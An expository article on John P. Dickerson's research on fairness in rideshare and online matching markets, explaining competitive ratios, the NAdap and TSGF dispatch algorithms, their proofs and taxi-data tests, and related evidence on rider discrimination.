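# John P. Dickerson's work on fairness in rideshare and online matching markets

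## The matching problem and why fairness entered it

Online matching is a family of problems in computer science in which requests arrive one at a time, and a dispatcher must assign each one to a provider or reject it before the next appears. Each decision is final. Internet advertising drove most of the early research, with web searches as the requests and advertisers as the providers. Uber and Lyft face the same problem with riders and drivers. These platforms tend to aim for profit or short waits, and neither goal protects a rider whom drivers often refuse or a driver who keeps getting poor trips. Between 2018 and 2023, the computer scientist John P. Dickerson and several sets of co-authors studied how a platform could guarantee a minimum to the people it serves worst, and how much profit this would cost.

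Dickerson was a tenured professor at the University of Maryland and co-founded Arthur, which makes tools for monitoring AI models, according to a speaker biography from the AI Council conference. Since March 2025 he has run Mozilla.ai, an open-source AI company that the Mozilla Foundation set up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025).

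Dickerson is the only person who worked on all three fairness papers. *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (2019) is about riders at peak hours. Vedant Nanda, Pan Xu, Karthik Abinav Sankararaman, Dickerson and Aravind Srinivasan wrote it, and the AI conference AAAI published it in 2020. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) is about shared rides. Naveen Raman, Sanket Shah and Dickerson wrote it for the conference IJCAI. *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching* (2022) covers riders and drivers together. Seyed Esmaeili, Sharmila Duppala, Davidson Cheng, Nanda, Srinivasan and Dickerson wrote it, and AAAI published it in 2023.

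### Two drivers and three requests

Suppose a platform has two drivers, each with time for one trip, and three requests arrive in order. The table gives the profit in dollars from each possible pairing.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 10 | 8 |
| Second request | 30 | too far away |
| Third request | too far away | 6 |

A dispatcher who takes the best available match sends driver A to the first request. No driver can then serve the second request, driver B takes the third, and the platform earns 16 dollars. With hindsight, the dispatcher would have sent B to the first request and A to the second, earning 38 dollars. The first decision was reasonable when it was made, but it used up the only driver who could reach the valuable second trip.

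The competitive ratio measures this kind of loss. It is an algorithm's expected result divided by the best possible result with all arrivals known in advance, in the worst case over all inputs. On this sequence, the greedy dispatcher gets 16/38, or about 0.42, of the best possible result. An algorithm with a competitive ratio of one half would average at least half of the best possible result for any map, fares and pattern of demand.

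An algorithm can do little without information about future requests, so the papers assume that the platform has learned something from its records. They sort requests into request types, which share attributes such as start, destination and rider group. The platform knows how likely each type is to arrive in each round, but not which one will. Under fixed known arrivals (KIID), each round's request is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the odds are the same at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m. Under time-varying known arrivals (KAD), each round has its own distribution.

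Drivers can also reject requests. The acceptance probability is the chance that a proposed assignment of a request to a driver goes through. It depends on the pair: one driver may accept nearly every airport trip but few trips to a particular suburb. Patience is the number of failed assignments after which a driver or rider leaves. In the 2020 paper, a driver's patience is called a cancellation budget because platforms temporarily deactivate drivers who cancel too often.

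Computing the hindsight optimum over every possible sequence of arrivals is infeasible for a real city. The papers replace it with a benchmark linear program, an optimisation problem over average quantities. Its variables are the expected numbers of times that each request type is assigned to each driver. Its constraints must hold on average for any dispatcher, however well informed: a driver with time for one trip completes at most one, and a request type receives no more assignments than it has arrivals. Since even a dispatcher with perfect foresight obeys these constraints, the program's best value is a ceiling on what that dispatcher can earn on average. An algorithm that provably gets half of the ceiling therefore gets at least half of the hindsight optimum. However, the ceiling may be higher than anything achievable, so a low ratio may reflect a loose benchmark more than a poor algorithm.

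The 38-dollar plan never serves the third rider in the example. Under max-min fairness, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, the platform makes the outcome of the worst-off person, group or request type as good as possible. Two drivers can serve at most two of the three requests, so no plan can give every request more than a two-thirds chance of being served. The dispatcher can reach that limit with a lottery, sending the first request to A with probability one third, to B with probability one third, and otherwise rejecting it. The driver for each later request is then free with probability two thirds. The expected profit is 30 dollars, so fairness costs 8 dollars in this invented case, about a fifth of the profit.

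"Worst-off" can be defined in different ways. Nanda and colleagues divide the expected number of completed matches for each request type by the expected number of arrivals, and score the platform by the lowest ratio. An average over a type can hide bad luck within it, such as that of a rider who asks late in the rush, when the drivers have gone. The individual fairness measure in *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching* instead uses the lowest expected benefit in any round, so the late rider counts separately.

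### The 2018 model: returning drivers and profit alone

*Allocation Problems in Ride-Sharing Platforms* (Dickerson, Sankararaman, Srinivasan and Xu, 2017; published by AAAI in 2018) began the work on ride-hailing, and it aimed to maximise profit without considering fairness. It dropped the assumption in older matching models that a provider disappears after one match, because a taxi driver comes back after finishing a trip. In its model, a driver becomes unavailable for a random number of rounds, with a known distribution, and then rejoins the pool. Arrivals vary over time.

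The returning drivers need a new constraint in the benchmark. Write $x_{e,t}$ for the probability of making assignment $e$ in round $t$, $C_e$ for the number of rounds it occupies the driver, and $E_u$ for the assignments open to driver $u$. For every driver and every round,

$$\sum_{e\in E_u}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Pr[C_e>t-s]\,x_{e,s}\;\le\;1-\sum_{e\in E_u}x_{e,t}.$$

The first sum is the probability that the driver is still out on an earlier trip, and the second is the probability of a new assignment now. A driver cannot be in both situations, so the two add up to at most one.

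Solving the program gives a plan, the values $x^*_{e,t}$. The algorithm follows this plan at half strength. When a request of type $v$ arrives in round $t$, where $p_{v,t}$ is the probability of that arrival, it picks a free driver with probability

$$\frac{x^*_{e,t}}{p_{v,t}}\cdot\frac{1/2}{\beta_{e,t}},$$

where $\beta_{e,t}$ is the chance that this driver is free at that moment. Say the plan makes an assignment with probability 0.2, the request arrives with probability 0.5, and the driver is free with probability 0.8. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Multiply by the chances that the request arrives and that the driver is free, and the assignment happens with probability 0.1, exactly half of the plan.

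The quantity $\beta$ is hard to calculate because whether a driver is free depends on everything the algorithm did earlier in the day. The authors estimate it by simulating the algorithm many times up to round $t$ and counting how often the driver is free.

The formula works only if $\beta$ never falls below one half, since otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than one. The proof of this bound goes round by round. In the first round every driver is free. In any later round, if the algorithm has made every earlier assignment at half the planned rate, the probability that a driver is busy is half the first sum above. The constraint caps that sum at one, so the driver is busy with probability at most one half, and the algorithm can make this round's assignments at half the planned rate too. The expected profit is therefore half the benchmark, minus a small loss from sampling error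 in the simulations. This gives a competitive ratio of 1/2 − ε for any ε above zero, though a smaller ε takes more computing time.

The paper proves that no non-adaptive algorithm can do better than about 1/2 against the same benchmark. A non-adaptive algorithm fixes in advance its odds of choosing each driver for each request type, and it loses the request if the chosen driver is busy. The proof uses $K$ identical drivers, one request per round, and trips that last $K$ rounds. The benchmark serves every request in this setting. The best non-adaptive rule spreads requests evenly, which leaves each driver free a fraction 1/(2 − 1/K) of the time, so the rule serves that fraction of requests. The fraction is two thirds for two drivers and about 0.51 for thirty, and it approaches one half as $K$ grows.

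This limit applies only to algorithms that don't check which drivers are free. In the example, at most $K - 1$ drivers are busy at once, so a dispatcher who checked would serve everybody. For algorithms that do check, the only upper bound the paper cites is 0.823, which Manshadi, Gharan and Saberi proved in 2012 for drivers who serve once.

Dickerson and colleagues tested the approach on New York yellow-cab records from January 2013, with 30 randomly chosen cabs, about 550 request types and 288 five-minute rounds a day. They learned the arrival rates from 12 days and tested on the others. Methods that followed the linear program earned between 0.5 and 0.7 of the benchmark and beat both a greedy rule and a random choice among free drivers. Apart from a hybrid with the greedy rule, they ran two such methods, and both left out the simulated correction. The experiment is therefore better evidence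 for planning with a linear program than for the algorithm that has the proof. The set-up also sends each cab back to a fixed home location after every trip, which they acknowledge real drivers do not do.

Their profit formula shows how unfairness arises. An assignment is worth the length of the trip minus half the distance between the cab's home location and the trip, with a minimum of zero. A short trip from a district where no cab is based can be worth nothing whichever driver takes it, so the program loses no profit by never serving it.

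### The evidence of unequal treatment

Two years later, Nanda and colleagues added driver refusals and fairness to the model. They argued that drivers can be choosy at peak hours, when requests outnumber cars, and that a platform that considers only profit at those times may leave some request types with no driver at all. As evidence, they cited a news report that Black passengers waited an average of 1 minute 43 seconds longer and were "4% more likely to have drivers cancel on them." On the paper's poster, they attributed the figures to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles.

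The study behind the news report is Brown (2018), in *Ridehail Revolution*, a doctoral dissertation, and the report overstated its waits and badly understated its cancellations. Anne Brown sent 18 students, matched by age, dress and passenger rating, to hail 1,704 Uber, Lyft and taxi trips between two sites in Los Angeles in late 2017. Uber drivers cancelled on about 2 percent of white riders' requests and 6 percent of Black riders', a gap of 4 percentage points. That is three times as often, whereas "4 percent more likely" would have meant 2.1 percent. Lyft's gap was about the same size, though Brown could not rule out chance. The 1 minute 43 seconds is the top of the estimated range for Lyft, which starts at 32 seconds. In a later summary of the work, Brown (2019), in *The Equalizer*, gave the averages as 1 minute 4 seconds for Lyft and 52 seconds for Uber.

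Brown instead emphasized that, compared with taxis, the apps had nearly closed the racial gap in service, describing mobility as "delayed, but not denied." Taxi drivers cancelled more than a quarter of Black riders' requests, compared with about 15 percent of white riders', and Black riders waited ten and a half minutes longer. Only four of 1,271 app requests went unserved, because the software found another driver, on average 18 seconds after a cancellation.

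This fits the 2020 model loosely. The model's fairness measure counts completed matches, not waiting time, and on that measure Brown's Black and white riders did almost equally well. The audit covered only two central locations, by day and evening, so it cannot show what happens when cars are really scarce. Later work on race found something similar. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination* cites an experiment in which drivers cancelled on riders with Black-sounding names up to twice as often. The university's engineers found in 2024 that quick rematching removes much of the effect on waiting times.

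The US Justice Department sued Uber for 125 million dollars on 11 September 2025, alleging that the company and its drivers routinely refuse disabled riders with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and then charge some of them cancellation fees. Uber had already agreed to pay more than 2 million dollars to settle an earlier federal case over discriminatory fees, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sued by DOJ Over Passenger Disability Discrimination* (2025). The court denied Uber's motion to dismiss the 2025 suit on 5 March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*.

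On 9 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) sued Lyft on similar grounds, seeking 53 million dollars. The complaint alleges that Lyft receives thousands of reports of disability discrimination a year, according to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026). Lyft disputes the allegations and points to its rules, under which drivers who refuse riders with disabilities can permanently lose their accounts. Law360's *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders* reports that the riders in the complaint include former federal appeals judge David Tatel, whom drivers allegedly refused twice because of his guide dog.

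These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, they fit the 2020 model, which concerns a class of requests with a low acceptance probability, better than the figures on race do. ABC News reported that one blind rider told the government a Lyft driver had refused his dog at an airport and driven away without cancelling the trip. Nanda and colleagues had described a similar trick, in which drivers avoid the penalty by stalling until the rider cancels. They also assume that a platform can estimate acceptance probabilities precisely from its records, but where the records attribute a driver's refusal to the rider, the platform will overestimate how willing drivers are to take that rider.

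## Fairness to riders at peak hours: the 2020 paper

Nanda and colleagues model a short rush, such as one evening hour, in which requests far outnumber drivers. No new drivers join during the rush, and each driver completes at most one trip and then leaves. Requests arrive at fixed rates that the platform knows, so it might expect 15 requests of a given type on average without knowing how many will actually come, or when. When the platform assigns a request, the driver accepts with a known probability, independently of every other decision. If the driver refuses, the platform does not try anyone else. A rider who asks again counts as a new arrival.

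Each refusal also uses up part of the driver's cancellation budget, so serving unpopular riders can reduce profit. In their slides, Nanda and colleagues give an example with four requests and two drivers, each with a budget of 1. The first two requests are for trips to unpopular places, worth 1 and 2, which drivers accept half the time. The next two are for trips to popular places, worth 10 and 20. By the time these arrive, one driver has gone, so the platform can complete only one of them.

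The paper is inconsistent about when a driver leaves. According to its text, a driver is removed after cancelling "more than" the budget allows, so a driver with a budget of 1 could receive two assignments. Its linear programs and proof cap assignments at the budget, so the same driver could receive only one. If that driver accepts half of all requests, the chance of completing a trip under the text's rule is 75 percent, which exceeds the program's supposed upper bound of 50 percent. The proof therefore requires the stricter rule, under which a driver with a budget of 1 leaves after one refusal.

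The fairness score is the lowest ratio of matches to arrivals among the request types. If a platform expects 15 requests of the worst-served type and completes 3 of them on average, it scores 0.2.

### Two plans and the NAdap algorithm

The platform begins by solving two linear programs. For each possible pairing $f$ of a driver $u$ with a request type $v$, let $x_f$ be the expected number of assignments, $p_f$ the acceptance probability and $w_f$ the profit from a completed trip. Let $r_v$ be the expected number of arrivals of type $v$, and $\Delta_u$ the driver's budget. The profit program is

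$$\max \sum_f w_f\,p_f\,x_f$$

subject to

$$\sum_{f\in E_u} p_f x_f\le 1,\qquad \sum_{f\in E_u} x_f\le \Delta_u,\qquad \sum_{f\in E_v} x_f\le r_v,\qquad x_f\ge 0,$$

where $E_u$ and $E_v$ are the pairings open to driver $u$ and to type $v$. The first constraint allows each driver one completed trip on average. The second caps the driver's assignments at the budget, and the third stops the platform from assigning more requests than arrive.

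The fairness program keeps these constraints and changes the goal:

$$\max\;\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{r_v}\sum_{f\in E_v} p_f x_f .$$

A minimum is not linear, so the fairness program uses a standard reformulation that adds a variable $\eta$, requires every type's ratio to be at least $\eta$, and maximises $\eta$. Let $x^*$ be the solution of the profit program and $y^*$ that of the fairness program.

The algorithm, NAdap, mixes the two plans at random, using a profit weight $a$ and a rider weight $b$ with $a+b\le 1$. When a request of type $v$ arrives, NAdap follows the profit plan with probability $a$, picking each driver with probability $x^*_f/r_v$. With probability $b$ it follows the fairness plan in the same way, using $y^*_f/r_v$. Otherwise it rejects the request. For example, if the profit plan gives a driver 3 of a type's 15 expected requests, NAdap picks that driver a fifth of the time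 when it follows that plan.

NAdap is non-adaptive, so it loses the request if the chosen driver has already left. This wastes rides, but it makes the odds simple enough to calculate.

### The proof of the guarantee

The paper proves that NAdap's competitive ratio is at least $a/e$ for profit and $b/e$ for fairness, where $1/e$ is about 0.37. The proof needs a lower bound on the chance that a driver is still available in round $t$ of $T$. A driver is certainly available if they have accepted no assignments so far and have received fewer than the budget.

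In any one round, the chance that NAdap picks the driver and the driver accepts is

$$\frac1T\sum_{f\in E_u} p_f\,(a x^*_f+b y^*_f)\;\le\;\frac{a+b}{T}\;\le\;\frac1T,$$

because each plan allows the driver at most one completed trip. The chance of no acceptance in the first $t-1$ rounds is therefore at least $(1-1/T)^{t-1}$.

The paper bounds the chance that a driver has exhausted the budget with Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $L$ with probability at most its average divided by $L$. Each plan gives the driver at most $\Delta_u$ assignments over the hour, so the average number of assignments before round $t$ is at most $\Delta_u(t-1)/T$. The chance that the driver has exhausted the budget by then is therefore at most $(t-1)/T$.

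Multiplying the two bounds requires care because acceptances and assignments are not independent. But the platform is less likely to have picked a driver often if that driver has accepted nothing, so the budget bound still holds. The paper's appendix argues this one pairing at a time, and one step treats all of the driver's acceptance probabilities as equal. The conclusion holds without that assumption. Let $Q$ be the chance that NAdap picks the driver in a round, and $P$ the chance that it picks the driver and the driver accepts. Given no acceptance in that round, the chance that it picked the driver is $(Q-P)/(1-P)$, which is never more than $Q$.

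The driver is therefore available in round $t$ with probability at least

$$\left(1-\frac1T\right)^{t-1}\left(1-\frac{t-1}{T}\right).$$

Halfway through a long hour, this is about 0.61 × 0.5, or 0.30. Averaged over all rounds, it tends to

$$\int_0^1 e^{-s}(1-s)\,ds=\frac1e .$$

NAdap therefore makes every assignment at least $1/e$ times as often as the weighted mixture of the two plans would. The profit plan's share alone gives a profit guarantee of $a/e$, and the fairness plan's share alone gives a fairness guarantee of $b/e$. The profit guarantee excludes any profit that NAdap earns while following the fairness plan, which in practice can be most of the total.

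Markov's inequality also makes the bound pessimistic. With a budget of 1, a driver who has received no assignment cannot have accepted one, so the second factor is unnecessary. The average is then $1-1/e$, or 0.63, and the guarantees rise to $0.63a$ and $0.63b$.

### One driver and ten request types

NAdap's two guarantees add up to at most 0.37. Nanda and colleagues also state that no non-adaptive algorithm can have profit and fairness ratios that add up to more than $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, when measured against the two linear programs. They derive this limit from an example with many request types and one driver, who has a budget of 1.

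In an example with one driver and ten types, each type has one expected arrival over ten rounds, and every completed trip earns 1. The driver always accepts the first type and accepts each of the other nine with probability 0.1. The profit plan reserves the driver for the first type and earns 1. The fairest plan has to assign the driver to each of the other types ten times as often as to the first, to equalise all ten types' chances of a ride. It earns about 0.11, and each type gets a ride for 1.1 percent of its expected arrivals.

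Running NAdap on this example gives the following ratios.

| Profit weight | Rider weight | Profit ratio | Fairness ratio | Guarantees (profit, fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.37, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0, 0.37 |

With equal weights, the ratios add up to 0.69. This is slightly above the limit of 0.63, which applies only as the number of types grows and the reluctant types' acceptance probability approaches zero.

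The theorem holds for NAdap, but not for all the algorithms it is meant to cover. Its proof assumes that the driver's assignment probabilities sum to at most one across all request types, while the paper's definition of a non-adaptive algorithm requires this only within each type. In the example, a rule that always assigns the certain type to the driver and assigns each reluctant type with probability 1/9 gets about 0.49 for profit and 0.45 for fairness, which is better than NAdap with equal weights on both. With many more types, the same kind of rule gets about 0.43 on each, or 0.86 in total. The 0.63 limit therefore comes partly from how sparingly NAdap uses the driver, and it does not prove that profit and fairness must conflict this sharply.

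### Uncertainty and fairness as separate losses

In the first row of the table, fairness has no weight, yet NAdap falls 35 percent short of the profit benchmark. There is a 35 percent chance that the certain type never appears in ten rounds, and the benchmark is based on averages and doesn't account for that risk. Even a dispatcher who knew all the arrivals in advance would complete 0.69 trips on average, and NAdap's 0.65 is about 95 percent of that.

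Even a platform that cares only about profit, and so sets the profit weight $a$ to 1, has a general guarantee of only $1/e$. That factor likewise comes from uncertain arrivals, refusals, a loose benchmark and a cautious proof, rather than from fairness. Fairness lowers the proved profit guarantee further, from $1/e$ to $a/e$. In the example, moving from a profit weight of 1 to equal weights cuts the actual expected profit by about 45 percent, while the reluctant types go from no rides to rides for about 0.4 percent of their expected arrivals. That is a very poor trade, but the authors designed the example to be hard.

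Later work gives a better idea of the loss from uncertainty alone. In *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) showed that the best possible competitive ratio is about 0.82 when the platform knows the arrival distribution and aims only to maximise the number of matches. Not knowing the order and number of future requests can therefore reduce the number of matches by up to about 18 percent, even with no fairness goal and an algorithm that is free to adapt.

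Pan Xu, a co-author of the 2020 paper, later returned to its fairness measure in a model in which drivers never refuse. In *Promoting Fairness Among Dynamic Agents in Online-Matching Markets*, published at NeurIPS in 2024, Ma and Xu give an algorithm that achieves at least 0.63 of the best possible fairness. They prove that no online algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.73, even when fairness is the only goal.

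They also prove that an algorithm that serves every request it can has a ratio of at most one half, so a fair dispatcher must sometimes turn a rider away while a suitable car is free. With only one driver, however, first come, first served is optimal. That result depends on the driver never refusing a request. In the ten-type example, first come, first served would complete ten times as many trips for the type that drivers always accept as for each type they are reluctant to accept.

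A fairer result also need not reduce the total as much as NAdap's guarantees suggest. In *Beyond the Half-Approximation*, Borst and Springer (2026) studied a related problem in which fairness protects groups on the side that the platform knows in advance. Their algorithm equalises the groups' shares up to a chosen threshold and then maximises the total. If the platform can split each item between recipients, a threshold of one half gives a fairness guarantee of 0.39 and lowers the guarantee for the total from 0.63 to 0.60. NAdap with equal weights halves its profit guarantee. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but considering both aims in each decision may well work better than switching between two plans at random.

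### The New York taxi test

Nanda and colleagues tested NAdap with New York yellow-cab records from 7 to 8 p.m. on 31 January 2013. They reduced the data to 48 driver types, each able to complete one trip, and 24 request types with about 15 expected arrivals each, or 359 in total. Drivers could serve only requests that started in their own square of a coarse grid, with squares 0.05 degrees on each side. They tried budgets of 1, 2 and 3 and averaged 5,000 runs for each setting.

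Dickerson and his coauthors compared NAdap with two simple rules. Greedy assigns each request to the available driver who is most likely to accept. Uniform picks at random among all drivers who could serve the request, and rejects the request if the chosen driver has left. Almost every version of NAdap beat Greedy on both profit and fairness. Uniform was relatively fair, but some versions of NAdap beat it on both measures too. Results were similar on synthetic data with 100 drivers and 700 requests.

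Fairness reduced profit only slightly in the simulation. The plots published by Nanda and colleagues show profit ratios between roughly 0.68 and 0.76 for a budget of 1, and between roughly 0.49 and 0.54 for larger budgets. The fairness ratios vary far more. Within each profit range, the least profitable method earns about a tenth less than the most profitable one, whereas lowering the profit weight from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the proved profit guarantee by almost 90 percent. The guarantees are therefore a very poor predictor of how much profit is lost to fairness in this simulation.

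The authors suspect that the two plans were often very similar. That is likely, since with more than seven requests per driver, either plan can keep most drivers busy, and profit depends only on trip length.

The test's results on discrimination are harder to interpret. The taxi records don't include race, so the authors assigned it at random, with one disadvantaged rider for every two advantaged riders and three disadvantaged drivers for every advantaged driver. They also invented the acceptance probabilities, which after scaling were 0.8 when driver and rider were both advantaged, 0.65 when both were disadvantaged, and 0.55 for mixed pairs. With this mix of drivers, a randomly chosen driver accepts a disadvantaged rider 62.5 percent of the time and an advantaged rider 61.25 percent of the time. The "disadvantaged" riders are therefore slightly less likely to be refused, the opposite of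 the problem that motivated the paper. Advantaged riders are accepted more often only if the platform sends them the drivers who favour them.

Greedy is also a weak baseline. It maximises the chance of acceptance, not profit, so on the synthetic data, where profit varies between drivers, it may miss a much more profitable match. In the New York data, every driver earns the same from a given request, so Greedy chooses the highest immediate expected profit, but it never holds a driver back for a longer trip. A fairer test of the profit claim would include a rule that turns down short trips when drivers are scarce.

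The scarcity is partly artificial, because each driver is allowed only one trip. In the original hour, 10,814 drivers completed 35,109 trips, an average of more than three each. With one trip per driver, at most 31 percent of those trips could take place, and in the reduced sample the maximum falls to 48 out of 359, or 13 percent. In the program, a budget of 1 means that each driver gets one assignment, which the driver accepts at most 80 percent of the time, so the maximum falls again to about 11 percent. Even with a perfect fairness ratio, the worst-served type would therefore go without a ride almost nine times out of ten.

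The paper says that NAdap performs well even when some of its assumptions fail. The test as described doesn't show this, because it uses known arrival rates, known acceptance probabilities and drivers who leave after one trip, all of which the theory also assumes. NAdap's results stay above the proved minimums, as the theorem guarantees under those assumptions.

### Refused requests and returning drivers

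The authors acknowledge two limits: NAdap never reassigns a refused request, and drivers don't return within the hour. The first matters more for fairness, because the apps in Brown's study got almost every rider a car by rematching riders quickly.

In one recent model, the platform can try several partners in turn for the same request, up to a patience limit. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026) proves that a greedy rule then guarantees half of the best total value, even without knowledge of future arrivals. The paper sets no fairness goal, so the rule could still neglect the same riders every time.

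Lyft's dispatch system already offers a refused ride to another driver a few seconds later, in another cycle. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's data to simulate sending each request to several drivers at once. In the simulation, this shortened the time to find a match and increased completed matches, assuming drivers would accept as often as before. Its companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), gives an algorithm that chooses which drivers to notify and achieves at least 63 percent of the best total match value in a single cycle. Neither paper provides a guarantee for the worst-served riders, though faster rematching should help those whom drivers often refuse.

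Ben-Gal and Tzur (2025), in *Data-Driven Policies for the Online Ride-Hailing Problem with Fairness*, let vehicles return after each trip. They criticise the 2020 approach for using one plan, based on average demand, regardless of where the vehicles currently are. Their method solves many past scenarios with hindsight and uses the solutions to guide decisions in similar situations. It raised a combined score for service and geographical fairness by 1.4 percent over a baseline rule in a simulated city with 15 vehicles, and by 2.3 percent in a harder version. These gains are small, the method has no worst-case guarantee, and the model doesn't account for drivers refusing trips.

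NAdap also depends on a separate acceptance probability for each pair of driver and request type, and a platform may not want to use these estimates. Ekbatani and colleagues consider a version of Lyft's problem with one common acceptance rate for all drivers, "for fairness or simplicity." A dispatcher using a common rate cannot steer cars away from riders whom drivers tend to refuse, but also cannot protect those riders as NAdap's fairness plan does, by giving them extra assignments to make up for the refusals.

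## Fairness to riders and drivers at once: the 2023 paper

When NAdap gives extra assignments to riders who are often refused, drivers bear some of the burden by losing time and using up their cancellation budget. The 2020 model guarantees them nothing in return. In *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching*, Esmaeili and colleagues note that earlier guarantees covered, at most, profit and one side of the market. They aimed to give guarantees to the platform, the drivers and the riders together.

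The closest earlier work on drivers is Xu and Xu's *Trade the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020). They studied quiet hours, when riders can easily cancel on drivers they don't want, and cited a news report that Black drivers earned $13.96 an hour while all other drivers averaged $16.08. Despite the paper's title, their model measures trips rather than income, maximising the lowest number of completed trips per driver in any driver type. Xu and Xu (2024) added tests on synthetic data in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between System Profit and Income Equality Among Ride-hailing Drivers*. For riders, Ma, Xu and Xu's *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) maximised the lowest share of requests served in any group, with no profit goal. The introduction to the 2023 paper wrongly lists this work among those that protect drivers.

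### Three values for every trip

Esmaeili and colleagues give each pairing of a driver and a request one value for the platform, one for the driver and one for the rider. In their New York test, the platform's value is the length of the trip, the driver's is that length minus the distance to the pick-up, and the rider's is the negative of the pick-up distance. A 10-kilometre trip with a pick-up 3 kilometres away is therefore worth 10 to the platform, 7 to the driver and −3 to the rider.

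Group fairness is the average expected benefit in the worst-off group, measured per driver for drivers and per arriving request for riders. Individual fairness for drivers is the same measure with each driver counted as a group of one. For riders, individual fairness is the lowest expected benefit in any round.

This last definition protects less than its name suggests. Because the expectation averages over everyone who might arrive in a round, the measure protects people who ask at an unlucky time but not people of an unpopular type. Suppose half of the expected requests in every round come from a suburb and half from the city centre. A platform that serves every city-centre request and no suburban ones gets the same score as one that serves each request with probability one half.

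### How TSGF works

The algorithm, TSGF, extends NAdap to three plans. Each plan comes from a linear program with the 2020 constraints on drivers and two new ones on riders. The authors first split up common request types so that each has one expected arrival. In the notation of the 2020 programs, with $\Delta_v$ for the patience of riders of type $v$, the new constraints are

$$\sum_{f\in E_v}p_f x_f\le 1,\qquad \sum_{f\in E_v}x_f\le\Delta_v .$$

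The first constraint allows each expected request at most one completed trip, and the second limits how many drivers the platform can try. The three programs differ only in their goal, which is to maximize profit, help the worst-off group of drivers, or help the worst-off group of riders.

Like NAdap, TSGF chooses a plan at random for each request, but it uses a driver weight $d$ as well as the profit weight $a$ and rider weight $b$. The three weights sum to at most one.

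The chosen plan gives a fraction for each driver, and TSGF turns these fractions into offers through dependent rounding, which makes linked random choices. Suppose the plan assigns a request to four drivers in amounts of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 2. Dependent rounding selects exactly two of the four, and each driver's chance of selection equals the planned amount. The number selected never exceeds the rider's patience. TSGF then tries the selected drivers in random order, skipping any who have left, until one assignment succeeds. Unlike NAdap, TSGF can therefore offer a refused request to another driver. Xu and Xu had used the same procedure in their driver-income model.

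### Where the guarantees come from

The proof for fixed known arrivals requires that a driver whom the plan might assign to a request is still on the platform and that no other driver has already taken the request.

The 2020 argument about cancellation budgets covers the driver's availability, and it contributes a factor of $1/e$ when averaged over all rounds. The random order takes care of the competition. Any other selected driver comes earlier in the order half of the time, and selecting one driver never makes the selection of another more likely. In any round, an available driver therefore receives the assignment under the profit plan with probability at least

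$$\frac{a\,x^*_f}{T}\Bigl(1-\frac12\sum_{f'\ne f}p_{f'}x^*_{f'}\Bigr)\ \ge\ \frac{a\,x^*_f}{2T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $x^*$ is the profit plan, and the sum runs over the other drivers who could take the request. The sum is at most one because the plan allows each request one completed trip. Combining the two factors gives a profit guarantee of $a/(2e)$, or about $0.18a$. The same calculation gives $b/(2e)$ for riders and $d/(2e)$ for drivers. With equal weights, each aim is guaranteed at least about 6 percent of its best possible value.

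Both factors are conservative. If riders have a patience of 1, TSGF selects at most one driver per request, so no other driver can take the request first and the factor of one half is unnecessary. Xu and Xu's model puts no limit on drivers' patience, which raises the availability factor from $1/e$ to $1-1/e$ and the guarantee to 0.32 times each weight. Their second algorithm evens out the chances of trying different pairings and reaches 0.46. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than 0.51 for either of their aims against this kind of benchmark, which leaves limited room for improvement without a better benchmark.

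Under time-varying known arrivals, the guarantee for each aim is half its weight, but only if every assignment succeeds. In this case, TSGF follows a weighted blend of the three plans at half strength, as the 2018 algorithm did with its single plan, and the proof uses the same round-by-round argument.

The guarantee is higher because nobody refuses, not because the platform knows how demand changes over time. If every assignment succeeds, patience doesn't matter and a request never needs a second driver. Fixed arrivals are a special case of time-varying ones, so the better guarantee also applies to them when nobody refuses. However, the stronger theorem assumes there are no refusals, and unequal refusals were a large part of the motivation for this research.

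Esmaeili and colleagues treat individual fairness as a form of group fairness. They copy each request type once for every round, and each copy can arrive only in its own round. The copies for one round form a group, and each driver is a separate group. With 20 request types and 100 rounds, this produces 2,000 types in 100 rider groups. The worst-off rider group in the new problem is the worst-off round in the old one. Since each copy arrives in only one round, the new problem always has time-varying arrivals, and the guarantee of half of each weight again requires that nobody refuses.

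### How far the aims can conflict

Esmaeili and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee ratios for platform, drivers and riders that add up to more than 1. In their example, three drivers can each complete one trip, and there are three request types, with enough requests that every type is almost certain to appear. Each pairing is worth 1 to one party and nothing to the other two.

| | Request type 1 | Request type 2 | Request type 3 |
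|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | platform | rider | driver |
| Driver 2 | driver | platform | rider |
| Driver 3 | rider | driver | platform |

A platform that optimized only for profit could earn 3. One that optimized only for drivers could give each driver a benefit of 1, and one that optimized only for riders could give each rider type a total benefit of 1. But there are only three trips to share out. A trip that benefits the platform adds one third to the profit ratio. A trip that benefits a driver adds at most one third to the drivers' ratio, because the worst-off driver cannot do better than the average, and the same is true for riders. The three ratios therefore sum to at most 1.

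This limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every input, even one where the three parties want completely different things. Real interests overlap, and in the New York test every method's three ratios add up to more than 1. TSGF's guarantees are also well below the limit, totaling 0.18 with refusals and 0.5 without them.

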